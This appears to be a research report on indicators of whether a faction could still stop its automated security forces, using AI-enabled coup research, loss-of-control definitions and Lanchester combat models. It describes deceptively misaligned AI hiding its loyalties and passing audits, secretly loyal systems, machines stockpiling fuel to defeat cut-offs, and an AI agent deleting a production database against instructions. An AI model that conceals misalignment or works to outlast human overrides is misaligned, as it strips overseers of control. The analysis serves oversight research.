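# Indicators of a faction's remaining capacity to override its own automated forces

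## What does it mean for a faction to be able to override its automated forces?

Governments and other ruling groups stay in power partly because people are willing to use force for them. Soldiers, police officers and prison guards apply that force, commanders direct it, and clerks, mechanics and fuel drivers keep it supplied. Any of them can refuse. In this report, a *faction* is a group that holds or seeks power and commands its own means of force, such as a military junta, a president's inner circle, or the leadership of a company with armed machines. An *enforcement role* is a job whose holder applies, directs, supplies or can withhold force. Some researchers now expect that AI will become able to fill most or all of these roles. A faction that replaced people with AI in these roles would keep its right to give orders, but it might not keep the means to stop its machines if they no longer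 complied. Nobody yet knows how to measure whether a faction still has those means.

### The people a ruler needs

Coups show how much a ruler depends on the expectations of ordinary soldiers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explained this in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers caught up in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince each unit that the others have already joined them, which is why they capture radio stations and broadcast believable claims of victory. A sitting ruler relies on the same logic, since a soldier who hates the regime will keep making arrests as long as he expects his colleagues to.

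This makes human obedience conditional, sometimes on very little. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through much of society. He said that soldiers in the United States are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president would find it very hard to get their help with an illegal seizure of power.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described what automation could do to this arrangement in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators, they point out, need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and the reluctance of such people to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts, and could also control robots able to replace a soldier, would remove the need. A leader could then have a workforce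 loyal to one person. The replacement could extend to the leader's own supporters, down to the closest allies, because their loyalty is conditional too. (Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing their labour, with no coup at all.)

The three authors do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect pressure to make military systems follow the law, and they expect the armed forces to be cautious. But they also expect that caution to give way under competition with rival powers, in a crisis, or because a head of state insists. In one of their scenarios, the builders of a robot army train it to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. Cost also favors automation. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to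 run, which could fall below $1 once production scales up. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. These forecasts concern systems well beyond those of April 2025, when the authors noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

A ruler with 100,000 enforcers, all human, can never be sure that an order to fire on a crowd will be carried out, because a great many people have to pass it on and obey it. If the ruler replaces people with machines over some years, keeping the total the same, the number of humans might fall to 60,000, then to 5,000, then to 200. The danger of a mutiny falls with it, but so does the number of people the ruler could send against any part of the force that stopped obeying.

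### Trusting the machines

That second loss matters if the machines are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their makers or users did not intend. They might also hide their misalignment. Forethought briefly raises the possibility that people could stage a coup with deceptively misaligned AI without knowing it was misaligned, and that the coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power themselves.

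Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research, made the argument more fully in the LessWrong comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the post that presented the report. A reader had suggested that a human takeover might be the lesser evil if it prevented an AI takeover. Finnveden replied that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would probably make things very easy for misaligned systems. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily use humans to keep it in check because most humans would oppose the coup.

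According to another comment in the thread, such plotters might train AI to conceal its loyalties and pass every audit, deploy it without proper safeguards, and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. The comment also suggested that misaligned AI could "divide and rule" by offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence with each bargain.

This argument comes from a comment thread and isn't supported by an actual case. It is also stronger the more unpopular the faction is. An elected government that automated its police with wide support could still find thousands of people willing to inspect the machines and, if necessary, fight them, while a junta that bought machines because its conscripts kept deserting could not. So the argument applies most to factions that automate because they have run short of willing people, and much less to those that automate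 to save money.

Finnveden thought a ruler could take some reassurance if AI systems had been able to take over a country and then handed power to the person who gave the order, because alignment would then probably be going well. Another participant doubted this, since AI that had found it convenient to take over the United States through humans might still find them useful for some time while it accumulated more power. Finnveden partly conceded the point and described a case in which AI systems are practically certain to end up in control but keep a human leader, who believes he is in charge, because that is convenient for international politics.

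Others think that humans would have very little to offer. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that almost no problem gets easier for a superintelligence when people are involved. Its examples are chess, where a human and an AI together play worse than the AI alone, and medical diagnosis, where doctors using AI often do worse than the AI by itself. These examples concern people as workers, whereas the leader in Finnveden's case is useful because foreign governments recognise them, and we can infer little from chess about how long that would last. In either case, there could be a period in which the machines obey orders but their obedience isn't evidence that the leader could override them. A ruler who has watched the machines comply for five years may have learned only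 that they comply when little is at stake for them.

### Override in name and in fact

*Automated forces* are weapons, robots, surveillance and command software that carry out enforcement with little or no human labour. *Overriding* them means stopping, redirecting or replacing them. A faction has *nominal override* if it has the legal or technical right to do this, whether or not an attempt would work. It has *enforceable override* if an attempt would succeed even if the automated forces did not cooperate.

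An override could work in three ways. This classification is provisional and was made for this report to help decide what to measure. Neither AI safety research nor military doctrine has an established one.

- *Recall* is an order that the automated forces obey. It is quick and costs almost nothing, and the ruler uses it every day. It fails exactly when the forces do not cooperate.
- *Cut-off* is the withdrawal of something the forces need, such as electricity, fuel, ammunition, spare parts, communications or computing power. It can work on an unwilling force, provided that humans really hold the input and the machines can neither seize it nor do without it for long.
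- *Defeat* is the use of superior force. Humans might supply it, or a second automated force might, though the ruler would then need an override for the second force as well.

An off switch can be a form of recall or cut-off, depending on how it is wired. It is recall if pressing it sends a message that the machine's own software must read and act on, and cut-off if pressing it opens a circuit breaker in a building that people guard. The switch's label and the contract clause that requires it may be the same in both cases.

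With 60,000 humans and 40,000 machines, the ruler probably has all three routes. If the machines stop responding, the ruler can send soldiers against them, and drivers can stop delivering their fuel. With 5,000 humans, defeat looks doubtful, but cut-off may still be possible if those 5,000 include the crews of the power stations and supply depots. With 200, the ruler has little beyond recall, unless those 200 happen to work in exactly the right places. At every stage the ruler is still the constitutional commander-in-chief and has the same console, so nominal override is unchanged. The example shows that enforceable override can end without any visible change in the ruler's authority, but it can't show where that happens, because the figures are invented and a machine is not worth exactly one soldier.

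A recall could fail even if most of the machines obeyed it. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might succeed with 10% of the AI systems secretly loyal to him, if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Similarly, at the stage with 5,000 humans and 95,000 machines, if 9,500 machines ignore the recall and the other 85,500 stand still, the ruler has only the 5,000 people to stop the 9,500.

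A ruler with an enforceable override may still not dare to use it, because stopping the automated forces would end the regime. Cutting the power to 99,800 machines, for example, would leave 200 people to police a country.

### Whether the AI misbehaves, and whether anyone could stop it

Discussions of AI control often confuse whether a force behaves well with whether anyone could stop it. A ruler who is asked "could you stop your machines?" may answer "they are perfectly loyal", which doesn't answer the question. A force can misbehave and still be easy to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The system plainly misbehaved, but regaining control was simple. A force that behaves well but that nobody could stop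 produces no incident to report.

Official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it in terms of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which mainly describes what humans can do. The International AI Safety Report, drafted by a large international panel of experts, defines it as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This second definition describes something that has already happened and includes the lack of a clear remedy.

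Stix and colleagues tried to organize such definitions by sorting outcomes into degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They rated these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest degree, *Deviation*, is fairly easy to contain and causes some harm, but less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

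Of the two scales, severity and persistence, persistence is the one that matters for override. But for lack of better data, the authors used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so every scenario that ranks high on one ranks high on the other. The chart cannot show a force that has done no harm but that nobody could stop. They list cases where severity and persistence differ as a subject for future research.

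A second idea from the same paper, the *state of vulnerability*, fits the problem better. In this state, a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's goals. For example, an odd string of characters made earlier language models give nonsensical answers because the string hardly ever appeared in their training data. Humans can create the state of vulnerability by giving AI systems wide powers in places such as the military, or AI systems can create it by getting around the limits people set. Until the trigger comes, the loss of control is "suspended", and people may be unable to tell whether they are in this state or why nothing has happened yet.

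The definition concerns society as a whole and what an AI system can reach, so applying it to a ruler and the remaining human soldiers is an extension, though a small one. A faction that automates its enforcement hands over weapons, communications and the authority to use them, which are the kinds of resources and permissions the definition covers. In the running example, the ruler with 200 humans may be in a state of vulnerability from the day the last large human unit disbands, even if the machines then work flawlessly for ten years. In that case, the ruler lost the capacity to override them at the start of those ten years. Solving alignment would make the trigger less likely, but the ruler would be no better able to stop the machines if they malfunctioned or were hacked.

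Stix and colleagues go further and argue that a society in this state will probably lose control sooner or later, because nobody can guarantee that malfunctions will never happen. That conclusion depends on how likely a disastrous malfunction is each year, which they do not estimate. If the chance stays at 1% a year, it comes to about 40% over fifty years. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. They note that the risk changes whenever a system's abilities, surroundings or permissions change, which is a reason to doubt that it would decline smoothly. Even if an eventual loss of control is not probable, a faction can lose the ability to override its forces before anything goes wrong, so a clean record is poor evidence that it still has that ability.

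### What there is to measure

No one has validated a measure of how much ability a faction still has to enforce an override of its automated forces. Even for loss of control in general, Stix and colleagues list among their open questions which indicators would show that a small incident is a warning of a larger one, and at what capability thresholds new safeguards should be introduced.

The simplest candidate indicator is the share of enforcement roles that humans still hold. Others are whether a human chain of command can work without the automated one, how long the faction would need to rebuild a human force able to do the essential work, and which power supplies, networks and depots people physically control. Drills could test whether someone would give the order to stop in time, and whether the machines would obey it. It also matters who checks each indicator, since a ruler, a rival general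 and a foreign inspector would see different things, and all three may be relying on reports from the automated forces. The evidence comes from research on coups and civil-military relations, reliability engineering, studies of how people supervise machines, arms-control verification, current military practice and writing on AI risk, though most of it was gathered for other purposes.

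## What would an indicator have to measure?

A headcount or a drill result is useful only if it helps show whether an override would work. This requires at least one route (recall, cut-off or defeat) to succeed in time, with consequences the faction would accept. Those consequences don't affect whether an attempt would succeed, but an override the faction would never attempt is of little use to it.

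### Acting in time

The time condition is an inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < override window

The *override window* opens at the first detectable sign of trouble and closes when override no longer works, perhaps because the machines have taken over the fuel depots. The time to notice runs from the first sign until someone understands that it calls for a response. The time to decide runs from then until someone with the authority gives the order. The time to act runs from the order until the machines have stopped, which may be much later.

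How long a faction needs to override its automated forces depends on the route. A recall takes seconds if the machines obey it. A cut-off takes the time needed to close off the supply plus the forces' *endurance*, which is how long they can keep working on what they have stored. Defeat takes as long as moving troops into place, or much longer if the faction must first recruit and train them.

Suppose the ruler with 5,000 humans and 95,000 machines needs two days to notice the trouble and one to decide, depot crews need another day to stop deliveries, and the machines can run for ten days on the fuel they hold. The total is 14 days, so a 20-day window is long enough. If the machines' fuel stocks then grow to last 20 days, the total becomes 24 days and the cut-off fails, even though nobody has left the force and no rule has changed.

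Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants use a similar inequality, comparing the response time with the "process safety time". *Process Safety Time*, from the industry association EEMUA, defines this as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of this period, to leave a margin for error. By that standard, a response that takes 14 days out of 20 leaves too little margin.

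The reactor comparison fails when machines are deceptive. Operators can detect a reactor overheating, but misaligned machines might give no sign of trouble until they had already secured their fuel, leaving no window for a response. The inequality is therefore most useful for malfunctions and open disobedience. To guard against deception, a faction would have to keep track of its own capacity to override while everything still seemed fine.

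*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and points out that late detection can leave a working off switch unused. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, say people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the AI does in time to prevent serious harm. They apply this definition to AI coding agents inside a typical AI company, where one of their concerns is a 30-minute delay in monitoring agents that can do a great deal in that time.

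They also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks name someone who may expand a system's use before an audit, but nobody who may reduce it. They acknowledge that someone may well have that job internally. A security force with the same gap would know who can deploy its machines, but might spend the first day of a crisis finding out who can recall them.

A faction can also meet the time condition by making the window longer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module on protecting nuclear material, gives an example in which attackers need 155 seconds to enter a site, take highly enriched uranium and leave, and guards need 140 seconds to arrive after an alarm. The attackers use a ladder to get over the fence sensors, so the first good chance to detect them is at the building's door, when only 100 seconds remain,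 too few for the guards to arrive in time. The site then adds cameras, a second hardened door and restraints on the containers. The attack now takes 240 seconds, and about 160 remain after the attackers break through both doors, so the same guards arrive in time. For a faction, the equivalent of the second door might be a power station that would take machines a long time to capture.

### At a price the faction would pay

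The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), now defines loss of control to include cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as those in which it is impossible. Gruetzemacher's list of emergency measures goes as far as shutting down power grids and factories, which could itself cause a catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and so recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power. If that is right, backup generators in hospitals add to a government's capacity to override its automated forces, because they reduce the harm from cutting the power. The argument is plausible, but Gruetzemacher offers no data on how leaders make this choice. It also applies less to a junta that mainly fears losing office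 than to a government that cares about its hospitals.

The time condition is also harder to meet when an override would do the faction great harm. A ruler who expects an override to end the regime will delay while asking for more evidence, consulting more people and hoping the problem goes away.

### Adding up the routes

A faction with several routes is better off than its best single route suggests. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail:

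P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − P(recall)) × (1 − P(cut-off)) × (1 − P(defeat))

Reliability engineers use this formula for backup components. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) gives it for a "parallel" system, which fails only when every component fails. If recall works with probability 0.5, cut-off with 0.4 and defeat with 0.1, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has estimated the probabilities for a real force.

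If a force does not cooperate, the probability of recall is zero, and the formula gives 1 − (1 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46. This lower figure describes enforceable override, and it can move separately from the overall chance. If the faction buys better software and recall becomes 90% reliable, the overall chance rises from 0.73 to about 0.95, but the chance against an unwilling force is still 0.46. If the faction instead recruits enough soldiers to raise its chance of defeating the force from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance against an unwilling force rises to 0.58. A faction that watched only the overall chance could believe for years that it was getting safer while its hold over an unwilling force weakened.

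The assumption of independence is doubtful, because every route starts with someone noticing the problem. Suppose the ruler notices in time in only half of all cases, and that cut-off then works with probability 0.8 and defeat with probability 0.2. The two routes still succeed 40% and 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.42, slightly below the 0.46 expected if they were independent. Other shared causes of failure, such as a single communications network for all human units, could lower it further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues similarly that humanity's resilience has historically rested on having many parts that do not all fail in the same way.

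Numbers like 0.46 also look more exact than they are. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns its trainees about this problem and teaches a simpler method with ratings from "very low" to "very high". At each stage of an attack, the defenders must detect the intruder, recognise the threat, arrive in time and win the fight, so the stage gets the rating of its weakest element. They need to succeed at only one stage, so the whole site gets the rating of its best stage. An analyst could similarly rate each override route by its weakest condition and the faction by its best route, leaving out recall. A cut-off with excellent control of fuel but a "very low" chance of a timely decision would rate "very low".

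### Removing the humans, removing the machines

In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed describing a sector's dependence on humans and machines by how much its output would fall if all the humans disappeared from it, and how much it would fall if all the machines did.

In every major sector of the economy, she writes, removing the humans has always meant losing 100% of output. A combine harvester does nothing without people. But removing the machines from farming would probably also cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses do not have to add up to 100%, because people and machines need each other. Police air patrols, for example, need both drones and the mechanics who keep them flying, so removing either one would end the patrols.

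Cotra names three milestones. *Adequacy* is the first point at which removing the humans would reduce output by less than 100%, so the machines could continue alone, if poorly. At *parity*, removing the machines starts to reduce output more than removing the humans would. At *supremacy*, removing the humans would increase output.

For a security force, output might mean patrols, arrests and guarded buildings. The force reaches adequacy when its machines could keep even 5% of the patrols going indefinitely with nobody to repair, refuel or direct them. It reaches parity when the faction would lose more enforcement by giving up its machines than by losing all its people, although losing the people might still hurt it badly. It reaches supremacy when the remaining officers contribute nothing and hinder the machines.

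The two halves of the test relate to different conditions for override. The loss without humans shows how much people could achieve by withdrawing their labour, which is one form of cut-off, while the loss without machines shows much of what the faction would lose in a successful override. Suppose a force would lose 90% of its output without humans and 97% without machines. A general strike would nearly stop it, but would also leave the faction with almost no enforcement. If the figures later become 3% and 99%, a strike will have little effect, and an override by some other route will leave the faction with even less enforcement.

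For this purpose the test needs a time limit, which Cotra's definitions do not set. A force without mechanics might run normally for the first week and stop working entirely by the sixth month, but only the losses within the override window help the faction. The test also misses people who contribute little to daily output but could still help stop the force. Removing an armed reserve that never leaves its barracks would not reduce patrols, yet that reserve may be the faction's only means of defeating the machines. Similarly, a force could be past supremacy and still be easy to stop if humans guard the only power line.

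Adequacy is the hardest milestone to see. Cotra thinks AI research might already have passed it without anyone knowing, though she considers this unlikely. She argues that it could go unnoticed because nobody would hand research over to AI systems when they could barely manage it alone. A faction has even less reason to try, since sending all its soldiers and mechanics home for a month would be dangerous and produce a poor result. So a strike could lose its power to halt the force completely while everyone involved still thought the humans were indispensable. An epidemic or a real strike might, by accident, partly reveal whether the force has reached adequacy.

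Cotra expects that AI able to run all chip and energy production better without people would leave every country wholly reliant on a fully automated military. This forecast gives no way to measure how reliant a particular army has become. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many people AI systems would still need to keep themselves running. Cotra says there that weaker milestones of this kind will probably matter more for policy than complete self-sufficiency.

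### Proposals for measuring human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation weakens two ways in which security forces have kept governments tied to human interests. If a government badly harms the people its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

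"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes separate economic, cultural and political measures for detecting a decline in human influence. The economic measures include AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, the paper suggests comparing the amounts of popular content made by humans and by AI. The political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and "security apparatuses". The paper also recommends early warnings of feedback between these areas, such as AI wealth paying for lobbying that weakens the rules on AI.

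For security forces, "the role of AI" does not specify what to measure. It could mean the number of armed robots, the share of arrests that software initiates, or the share of power stations under machine guard, and these could move in opposite directions. Kulveit and colleagues say the main open questions are how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is badly compromised. They also write about the influence of people in general, rather than a single faction. A dictator with 200 loyal engineers at the right switches may be able to override the machines while the population has no influence over the dictator.

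Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) is the most precise attempt so far to build on these ideas. They say that no widely accepted metrics exist and borrow some from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They propose tracking *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement settles a matter, by how they are distributed, how small they can be, and how many of their members are human. For example, if any three officers on a board of five can authorise an attack, the smallest decisive coalition has three members, all human. If software takes over three of the seats, it can authorise an attack without any human vote.

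The model also covers a less visible mechanism, in which AI determines which options the human members see without voting itself. This affects the time to notice, because officers who rely on the machines for all their information about them may never see the first sign of trouble.

Whether the model can detect a loss of override depends on how one decides that a coalition is decisive. Under the rules, a board of five human officers with the right to halt the machines is as decisive as ever even if the machines would ignore it, so its override may be only nominal. The board could instead be counted as decisive only if the machines would actually stop, but that is what an indicator is meant to measure. Moon and Boudreaux come closer to the problem when they recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider a minimum level of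 human participation in military decisions.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the same research, Boudreaux suggests tracking some simpler trends: how often humans override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. The time available to decide fits the inequality well, but the override rate is harder to interpret. If officers reject 20% of a system's recommendations one year and 2% the next, the system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. Boudreaux says RAND is still developing "agency audits" that would assess such effects for each new AI model.

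The LessWrong post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the same difficulty about measures of AI adoption, since heavy use of AI can give people more power or less. It suggests sending human overseers cases they should flag and counting how many they miss. That would distinguish between the two explanations for the 2%. But as a commenter replied, such tests mostly catch failures the testers expected, and miss institutions that spot a problem but respond slowly or not at all.

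Other work shows how little has been measured. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose 8% of their capacity each year, a rate taken from research on outsourcing and on people who rely on AI. At that rate, half the capacity is gone in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%, which would halve capacity in about 23 years and four years respectively. None of these rates comes from a police force or an army. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses real-world evidence, but only about individual chatbot users.

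In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the idea of disempowerment to armed forces. They conclude that military disempowerment still lacks a formal definition, and that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before humans have given up their authority. They suggest following the same forces over many years, which would at least show whether human control is rising or falling.

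### Tests for a good indicator

An indicator has to change early enough to leave time for a remedy before the faction loses the ability to override its forces. A count of disobeyed orders fails this test, because a force may obey every order until the day it can no longer be stopped. The number of trained human mechanics could pass if it starts to fall years before the machines can repair themselves. If training new mechanics takes two years, a six-month warning is too late.

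An indicator must also be observable, and it should be hard for the faction or its machines to fake. Nuclear arms control offers a model. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors checked compliance with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. Experts can check such a measurement independently, but no one can yet measure an AI system's future behaviour in a way that all experts would accept. This favours indicators such as fuel stocks, manual circuit breakers and people present at a site over reports of the machines' loyalty. Physical evidence can mislead too, since a ruler could fill a control room with guards who don't know how to cut the power.

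Finally, each indicator should be tied to a named route, such as defeating the machines or cutting off their power. Suppose a faction dismisses 1,000 power-station workers and hires 1,000 infantry. The human share of the force is unchanged. The faction's chance of defeating the machines has risen slightly, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.12, but its chance of cutting them off may have fallen from 0.4 to almost nothing. Against an unwilling force, the chance that at least one route works drops from 0.46 to about 0.12. Neither the headcount nor a composite score based mainly on it would show this drop.

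## What does the share of enforcement roles held by humans show?

People are the easiest thing to count. A faction probably has enough people to stop its machines if its forces are still mostly human, and probably has too few if only a few hundred people are left. Between those extremes, the answer depends on which people are counted. At least three ways of counting are reasonable, and none has an agreed definition.

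The *headcount share* is the number of people in enforcement roles divided by the total number of people and machines in those roles. The *share of combat power* compares how strong the humans and the machines would be if they fought each other. The *share of blocking roles* covers only jobs whose holders can stop the force from acting by refusing to cooperate, such as armourers who issue ammunition, mechanics who repair the machines, and guards at command sites and data centres.

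### Three counts of one force

If the ruler's force has 30,000 humans and 70,000 machines, the human share of headcount is 30%. If a human and a machine fight equally well, the human share of combat power is only about 16%, because the usual formula squares each number. The force also has 4,000 posts in armouries, workshops, command sites and data centres. People hold 3,000 of them, so the human share of blocking roles is 75%.

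These figures are invented, but they show how easily the three counts can come apart:

| | Headcount | Combat power | Blocking roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original force | 30% | 16% | 75% |
| Each machine becomes five times as effective | 30% | 4% | 75% |
| 3,000 machines on patrol swap jobs with the 3,000 people in blocking roles | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| The ruler's staff count every ten machines as one swarm | 81% | 16% | 75% |

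The last row changes only how the force is counted. The combat figure stays the same because a unit of ten drones does ten times the damage of a single drone and is ten times as hard to destroy. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that the choice of unit does not affect who wins in the standard model. A headcount share means little without the counting rule, because the choice of unit greatly changes the headcount.

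Analysts sometimes try to fix this by giving better weapons a higher weight. In one of MacKay's examples, an army has 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, and counting each tank as 30 soldiers gives a total of 1,600 units. MacKay explains that this is a mistake, because numbers and quality affect a battle differently. In his model, squaring the 1,600 would overstate the army's strength by more than half.

The share of blocking roles has a different weakness, which is that it counts every post equally. If machines run one ammunition depot in four, humans hold 75% of the depots, but the machines may be able to draw everything they need from the other 25%. One person at the only switch for a data centre could matter more than 3,000 armourers. The share is useful only alongside an assessment of what the machines could do without each post.

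### How numbers count in a fight

The calculation behind the 16% comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published his equations during the First World War. Suppose that H humans fight M machines, that each human destroys h machines per day, and that each machine kills or disables m humans per day. Then

dH/dt = −mM and dM/dt = −hH

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives

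hH² − mM² = constant

Under *Lanchester's square law*, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The side that starts out stronger stays stronger throughout the battle, so it wins.

With 30,000 humans, 70,000 machines and equal effectiveness, the ratio of human to machine strength is (0.3/0.7)², or about 0.18. When the last human falls, about 63,000 machines remain, which is 90% of the original number. To match the machines, each human would have to be about 5.4 times as effective as a machine. If half the humans are unwilling to fight for the ruler, the human side's strength falls to a quarter, and each remaining human would have to be about 22 times as effective as a machine.

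The square law assumes that every unit can see and aim at every enemy unit, that everyone fights from the start, that effectiveness stays constant, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or receives reinforcements. MacKay compares this to a constant, bloody mêlée. A national security force would rarely fight like that, since its members are spread over many towns and bases.

Dispersal can reverse the result. MacKay shows that if a force is split into N equal groups and the enemy fights them one after another, its strength is divided by N. If the ruler's 30,000 humans stayed together and the 70,000 machines were split into six isolated groups, the humans would win with about 9,000 people left. If the machines were in five groups, the humans would lose. The machines could also fight human garrisons one at a time, and machines that share information quickly may be better at it. The units' locations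 and their ability to reach each other may therefore matter as much as their numbers.

Lanchester also proposed a *linear law*, in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by the number of fighters. It fits hand-to-hand combat, where a larger army cannot use all its extra soldiers at once, and unaimed fire into an area, where a larger army also offers more targets. In the example, the ratio of human to machine strength is then 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The machines still win, but with 57% of their number left, and humans who were 2.3 times as effective would match them. MacKay adds that a small, much more effective force may fight by something close to the linear law at first, even with aimed fire, because it has plenty of targets. If each human were three times as effective as a machine, the humans would lose under the square law but win under the linear one.

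### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law's best-known success is the Battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where the Japanese garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent analysis in which the square law achieved an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The linear law scored 0.90 and a logarithmic version 0.94. Because all three formulas fit this well, the battle gives only modest support to any one of them.

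Lanchester's equations fit other battles much worse. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the entire campaign, including air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tested the equations on detailed daily data from both battles. According to Liang and colleagues, that work showed that the basic laws were inadequate for Kursk, where loss rates changed over time, perhaps because of terrain and changing tactics.

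Lanchester argued that modern weapons made numbers count for more than they had in older forms of combat. If so, the relation between the sizes of two armies and the losses they inflict should have changed as weapons improved. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, found no significant change between battles from 1600 to 1900 and battles from 1904 to 1991. Lanchester's equations may still be useful over short periods. In another article, the institute cites a study of Korean War battles that predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 percent once the simulated units followed the tactics of the real ones.

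MacKay thinks the poor fit is unsurprising, because nobody keeps accurate daily records in a battle chaotic enough to match the assumptions. He also describes a more general formula, in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers raised to a power, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. He cites Hartley's analysis of many battles, which implies a power of about 0.7, so extra numbers help even less than under the linear law. The table shows how many times as effective as a machine each human would have to be for the two sides to be equally strong.

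| Humans | Machines | Power of 2 (square law) | Power of 1 (linear law) | Power of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 95,000 | 361 | 19 | 8 |
| 200 | 99,800 | about 249,000 | 499 | 77 |

The best-fitting exponent varies so much from battle to battle that MacKay considers this kind of formula of little use for predicting a particular one. The table is more useful for ruling out outcomes. An open fight looks unwinnable for 200 people whichever formula is used, but the outcome is uncertain for 30,000, since well-armed humans might plausibly be twice as effective as a patrol robot.

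None of these battles involved robots, and drones could make simple counts even less reliable. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm of drones defending against another. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm behaved as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The simulation covers a single scenario, but human soldiers could face a similar problem if they are included in the headcount but add almost nothing to combat power because their rifles cannot reach the drones above them.

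A few thousand human mechanics, by contrast, could do more for an override than their share of the headcount suggests, as long as the machines cannot repair themselves. MacKay considers an army in which 10% more support per fighting unit makes each unit about 5% more effective. If the machines relied on mechanics to that degree, a walkout by half the mechanics would eventually reduce the machines' strength by about 29%. Under the square law, the ruler's soldiers would have to destroy about 11,000 of the 70,000 machines for the same reduction.

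### Coups with very few soldiers

Small groups have sometimes seized a country. Forethought lists three coups from the political scientist Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, which involved 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear that a faction could stop its own machines with a handful of loyal people.

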